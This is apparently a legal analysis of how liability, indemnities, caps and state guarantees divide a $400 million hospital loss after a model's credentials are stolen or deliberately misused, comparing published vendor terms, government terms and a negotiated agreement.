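> The Ministry will pay any amount above €5 million that the Institution owes to third parties for harm caused by its use of the Model, or owes to the Developer under its indemnity, up to €500 million for each incident. It will pay third parties first. It may reduce its payment to the Developer if the Developer neglected the monitoring in Annex G.

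The ministry should charge the institution a yearly fee and lower it if the auditor finds that keys and accounts are well protected. A discount of more than €20,000 would restore the incentive that the guarantee removed in the calculation above, and the institution would notice it every year, even if no disaster occurred. If losses from an incident exceed the €500 million, parliament will have to decide who bears the rest, as Congress would after a nuclear accident.

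## A worked example: one intrusion under three sets of terms

This case and its figures are illustrative. An energy agency in an allied country outside Europe pays $2 million a year for a restricted model, which it reaches through a cloud host. A testing firm that works for the agency keeps a key to the agency's account on a laptop. A criminal steals the key and uses the model to break into a group of hospitals in California. Their systems stay down for weeks, and the hospitals lose $400 million.

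The hospitals sue, and the court divides the fault as follows:

- 60% to the agency, which never required the firm to use physical security keys and never checked where people signed in from;
- 20% to the firm, which left the key unprotected;
- 15% to the developer, whose monitoring flagged the thief's requests on the second day but whose staff did nothing until the fifth;
- 5% to the host, whose login system accepted a network address that the agency had not approved.

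The example assumes that the court compensates purely financial loss, which many courts would not do.

### Is $400 million plausible?

In May 2024, a ransomware attack forced Ascension, an American non-profit hospital system, to shut off access to its electronic health records. The attack cost roughly $1.3 billion, according to an analysis of Ascension's accounts by the news site STAT, reported in KFF Health News' *Ascension Suffered $1.3 Billion Hit From Cyberattack, Analysis Finds*. Ascension had 136 hospitals, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Ascension posts $1.8B annual loss; liquidity ‘remains strong,’ CFO says*, so the cost averaged about $9.6 million per hospital. At that rate, the thief in the example would have to disrupt about 42 hospitals.

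STAT's figure is an estimate, but Ascension's own results are consistent with it. Ascension (2024) reported losing only $79 million from recurring operations in the ten months before the attack. Healthcare Dive reports that patient volumes then fell by an average of 8% to 12% in May and June, and that the attack delayed billing and payments. These figures do not include harm to patients.

The method of entry is also realistic. In February 2024, criminals used compromised credentials to enter a remote-access portal at Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical payments. The portal had no multifactor authentication, and the criminals deployed ransomware nine days later, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Somebody watching for unusual behaviour would have had enough time to intervene.

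### What the hospitals recover

Sovereign immunity probably prevents the hospitals from suing the agency for its $240 million share of the loss. How much they can collect from the other defendants depends on whether each has to pay only its own share or can be liable for the whole loss.

| | Share of fault | Each pays only its share | Joint liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 60% | $0 | $0 |
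| Testing firm | 20% | $80 million | $80 million |
| Developer | 15% | $60 million | $300 million |
| Host | 5% | $20 million | $20 million |
| **Hospitals recover** | | **$160 million** | **$400 million** |

The $160 million is a maximum, because few testing firms could pay $80 million. If the firm had only $10 million and each defendant paid only its share, the hospitals would recover $90 million. Under joint liability they would still recover everything, but the developer's bill would rise to $370 million. The table is also based on the assumption that the hospitals collect the agency's share from the developer, but they could collect it from the host instead, or a court could divide it among the solvent defendants.

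California combines the two rules. Under Proposition 51, which its voters passed in 1986, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses, but each pays only its own share of non-economic losses such as pain and suffering. If $40 million of the total were compensation for patients' suffering, nobody would pay the agency's 60% of that part, and the victims would recover $376 million.

They would do better if the jury had to ignore the agency when dividing fault, because the developer's share would then rise from 15% to 37.5%. But the California Court of Appeal's *Collins v. Plant Insulation Co* (2010) makes that unlikely. Ulysses Collins, a welder, died after working with asbestos in naval shipyards. The trial judge told the jury not to assign fault to the US Navy because it was immune from suit. The appeal court ordered a new trial on the division of fault, reasoning that the Navy could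 be at fault even though it was immune. The same reasoning probably applies to a foreign agency.

The comparison of contracts below assumes that liability is joint and that the testing firm can pay its share. The developer has therefore paid the hospitals $300 million, of which $240 million is the agency's share.

### Does a thief's use trigger the indemnity?

Suppose the developer uses Anthropic's published terms. The agency's immunity from the hospitals' claims probably won't protect it from the developer's claims, because those terms require arbitration. Whether the developer gets its $240 million back then depends mainly on the indemnity.

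Anthropic's terms make the customer "responsible for all activity under its account", but the indemnity covers only claims related to "Customer's or its Users'" inputs and prohibited use. The difference affects how much the customer could owe, because only the indemnity is exempt from the liability cap of one year's fees, which is $2 million here.

The definitions favour the agency. "Users" are the customers and end users of whatever the customer builds on the model, so a thief is not a user. Even the testing firm fits this definition poorly, although it acts for the agency when it does its job. "Inputs" are submissions by the customer or its users, so the thief's prompts are not inputs.

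Leaving a key unprotected is not a use of the model, although the developer could point out that the indemnity covers claims "related to" prohibited use and that the hospitals blame the agency's carelessness. The developer could also argue that a customer responsible for all activity under its account should count as having used the model itself, but the drafters could have repeated the words about all activity in the indemnity if they had wanted it to cover that.

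The indemnity may also not cover the developer's own 15% of the fault. California law governs Anthropic's contracts with customers outside Europe. In *Goldman v. Ecco-Phoenix* (1964), the Supreme Court of California accepted that a contract can indemnify a party against its own negligence, but only if the wording is "clear and explicit". Courts must read that wording strictly against the party seeking protection. Anthropic's indemnity does not mention negligence.

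The terms provide that neither party counts as the drafter, so the agency cannot rely on the rule that unclear wording is read against its author. But the rule in *Goldman* depends on who benefits from the indemnity, not who wrote it. So even if the indemnity covers a thief, the developer will probably have to bear its own $60 million. The agency could also argue that the *Goldman* rule defeats the whole claim, because the developer would owe the hospitals nothing if it had not been careless itself.

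The published indemnity therefore probably does not cover the thief, though an arbitrator could decide otherwise.

The agency may have to pay for the developer's lawyers in any case, because the indemnity also contains a promise to defend the developer. When the hospitals file their claim, they may know only that the attack came from the agency's account, and may allege that its staff carried it out. In *Crawford v. Weather Shield Mfg. Inc* (2008), the Supreme Court of California held that a subcontractor had to honour its promise to defend a builder against claims about the subcontractor's negligence, even though a jury later found that it had not been negligent. The decision depended on the wording of a construction contract, but an arbitrator could apply the same reasoning to the agency. A defence costing $10 million would be five times the yearly fee, and the cap would not apply.

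The corresponding part of the indemnity in OpenAI's standard agreement covers "use of the Services in violation of this Agreement", without specifying whose use. That wording fits the thief's attack much better, and OpenAI's Trusted Access terms expressly extend to any use of the customer's credentials. The same theft could therefore cost the agency $240 million with one developer and $2 million with the other.

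### Published commercial terms

If the indemnity does not cover the thief, the developer can still claim that the agency broke the contract, for example by failing to report the theft promptly after learning of it. The developer can recover at most $2 million, leaving it with $298 million of the loss. It may not recover even the $2 million, because the terms also exclude consequential loss, and the agency will argue that the developer's payment to the hospitals falls under that exclusion.

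The agency pays its fees to the host, as Anthropic requires of customers who buy through a cloud marketplace. This probably doesn't affect Anthropic's liability cap, which is based on fees paid "for the Services" without specifying who received them. OpenAI's cap is based only on fees the customer paid to OpenAI, so under that wording the cap might be zero for a customer that paid a host.

The agency could owe far more under the host's contract, because the uncapped indemnity in AWS's terms covers a thief's use of the account. If the hospitals collect the missing $240 million from the host instead of the developer, the host can claim it all from the agency, whose bill would rise from $2 million to $240 million. The host would probably still bear its own $20 million, because of the exception for AWS's own breaches.

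The developer might try to invoke the host's indemnity, which also protects AWS's licensors. But AWS states that Anthropic sells its own models on Bedrock, whereas AWS sells Alibaba's Qwen models there. A company that sells directly to the agency looks less like a licensor of AWS.

### Terms adapted for a government

Now suppose that the agency's budget law forbids open-ended promises, and the developer adapts the terms that Anthropic wrote for US federal customers. Those terms make the customer's indemnity enforceable only "as permitted by applicable law". The agency then owes no indemnity, whether or not a thief counts as a user. The developer again recovers at most $2 million and bears $298 million.

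The host may lose its indemnity too. AWS's *recent changes* records that in September 2025 AWS revised its indemnity and liability limits to refer to limits imposed by applicable law. But Washington State law governs AWS's contract with customers in many countries, so AWS could argue that a foreign budget law does not apply. The agency should have both contracts name the statute that restricts it.

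This version gives the agency one promise that the published terms lack: the overall security of the service "will not materially decrease". If the developer reacted slowly because it had cut its monitoring staff after signing, the agency might have a claim for breach, subject to the same $2 million cap.

Under these terms, a developer that thinks there is a 0.5% chance each year of such a theft expects to lose about $1.5 million a year on a contract that brings in $2 million. Above roughly 0.67%, the expected loss exceeds the fee. The developer might therefore refuse to supply the agency, or ask its government for a guarantee.

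### A negotiated agreement

In the third contract, the agency pays the first $50 million, its insurance pays the next $100 million, and the state guarantees the remaining $250 million. The main clause could read:

> If anyone harms a third party by using the Model through the Institution's accounts or credentials, with or without permission, the Institution will pay the first $50 million of the loss, its insurer the next $100 million, and the Ministry the next $250 million. The injured party may claim directly from the Institution and the Ministry, which waive immunity from such claims. If the insurer has not paid within 90 days, the Ministry will pay in its place. Those who pay may recover from the Developer, the Host and any contractor in proportion to their fault, despite any limit on liability. The Ministry will recover first.

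The hospitals receive the full $400 million, even where each defendant pays only its own share, and they don't first have to prove how much of the fault was the developer's. Prompt payment matters to a hospital that can't send out bills, as Ascension's experience shows.

The ministry then recovers $80 million from the testing firm, $60 million from the developer and $20 million from the host. This reduces its own payment from $250 million to $90 million. Together, the agency, its insurer and the ministry bear $240 million, which equals the agency's share of the fault.

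| Theft, under joint liability | Agency, its insurer and state | Testing firm | Developer | Host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published terms, thief not covered | $2 million | $80 million | $298 million | $20 million |
| Published terms, thief covered | $240 million | $80 million | $60 million | $20 million |
| Government terms | $2 million | $80 million | $298 million | $20 million |
| Negotiated agreement | $240 million | $80 million | $60 million | $20 million |

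A developer may ask the ministry to give up its right to recover. The developer would then pay nothing for ignoring a warning for three days, and would have less reason to act faster next time. The words "despite any limit on liability" are just as important, because if the published caps still applied, the developer and the host would owe at most $2 million each and the agency's side would bear $316 million. This part of the agreement binds the host and the testing firm only if they sign it or sign matching promises.

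Being liable for the first $50 million gives the agency a reason to be careful. If better security cut the yearly chance of a theft from 2% to 0.5%, as in the earlier example, the agency would save an expected $750,000 a year.

### The same attack as deliberate misuse

Suppose instead that the agency's managers order their staff to break into the hospitals' network with the model, because they believe that a gang that attacked a power station is hiding there. The hospitals' systems crash, and the hospitals lose the same $400 million. Nobody stole a key this time and the testing firm had no part in the break-in, so the court puts 80% of the fault on the agency and leaves the developer at 15% and the host at 5%.

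If each defendant pays only its share, the hospitals now recover at most $80 million, half of what they could recover after the theft. Under joint liability they can still recover everything, but the developer has to pay $380 million and will argue more forcefully that the agency's deliberate act broke the chain of causation. If that argument succeeds for both the developer and the host, the hospitals recover nothing without a promise from the agency or its state.

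A ministry that waives immunity should know what liability it is accepting. According to LexBlog, a deliberate wrongdoer cannot reduce its liability under California law by pointing to other people's fault. The hospitals could therefore claim the full $400 million from the agency, including any compensation for patients' suffering.

The published indemnity now clearly applies, because the customer itself used the model in violation of the usage policy. The developer can claim the agency's $320 million share of the loss from the agency and bear only its own $60 million. If the agency refuses to pay, the developer still has to find state property it can seize.

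Under the government terms, the agency still owes no indemnity. If the cap holds, the developer recovers $2 million and bears $378 million. But many legal systems don't let a party limit its liability for deliberate harm, and the federal version makes an exception for liability that the law doesn't allow a party to exclude. So the developer would have a much better chance of getting past the cap here than after a theft.

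The negotiated agreement has a different weakness, since insurers generally refuse to pay for harm that the policyholder caused on purpose. Without the sentence that requires the ministry to pay in place of a missing insurer, the hospitals would receive $300 million from the agency and the ministry. They would have to sue for the rest, and where each defendant is liable only for its own share, they would still be $20 million short. With that sentence, the ministry pays $350 million and recovers $80 million from the developer and the host. The same sentence would help after a theft by someone working for a foreign state, if the policy excluded such attacks.

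| Deliberate misuse, under joint liability | Agency and state | Developer | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published terms | $320 million | $60 million | $20 million |
| Government terms, cap holds | $2 million | $378 million | $20 million |
| Government terms, cap fails | $320 million | $60 million | $20 million |
| Negotiated agreement | $320 million | $60 million | $20 million |

### The clauses that changed an outcome

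| Clause | After the theft | After deliberate misuse |
|---|---|---|
| The indemnity covers anyone using the agency's credentials | Moves $238 million from the developer to the agency | No change, because the agency's own use is already covered |
| The indemnity applies only as the law permits | Moves up to $238 million back to the developer | Moves up to $318 million to the developer |
| Victims can claim directly from the agency and the ministry | Hospitals receive $240 million more where each defendant pays only its share | Hospitals receive $320 million more under the same rule |
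| Those who pay can recover in proportion to fault, despite any cap | Returns $160 million to the ministry | Returns $80 million to the ministry |
| The ministry replaces an insurer that does not pay | Protects $100 million if the policy excludes the attack | Protects $100 million |

Only the direct claim and the ministry's promise to replace the insurer affect how much the hospitals receive. The other clauses divide the loss among the parties that signed. Tripling the liability cap to three years' fees might take lawyers weeks to negotiate and would shift only $4 million among those parties.
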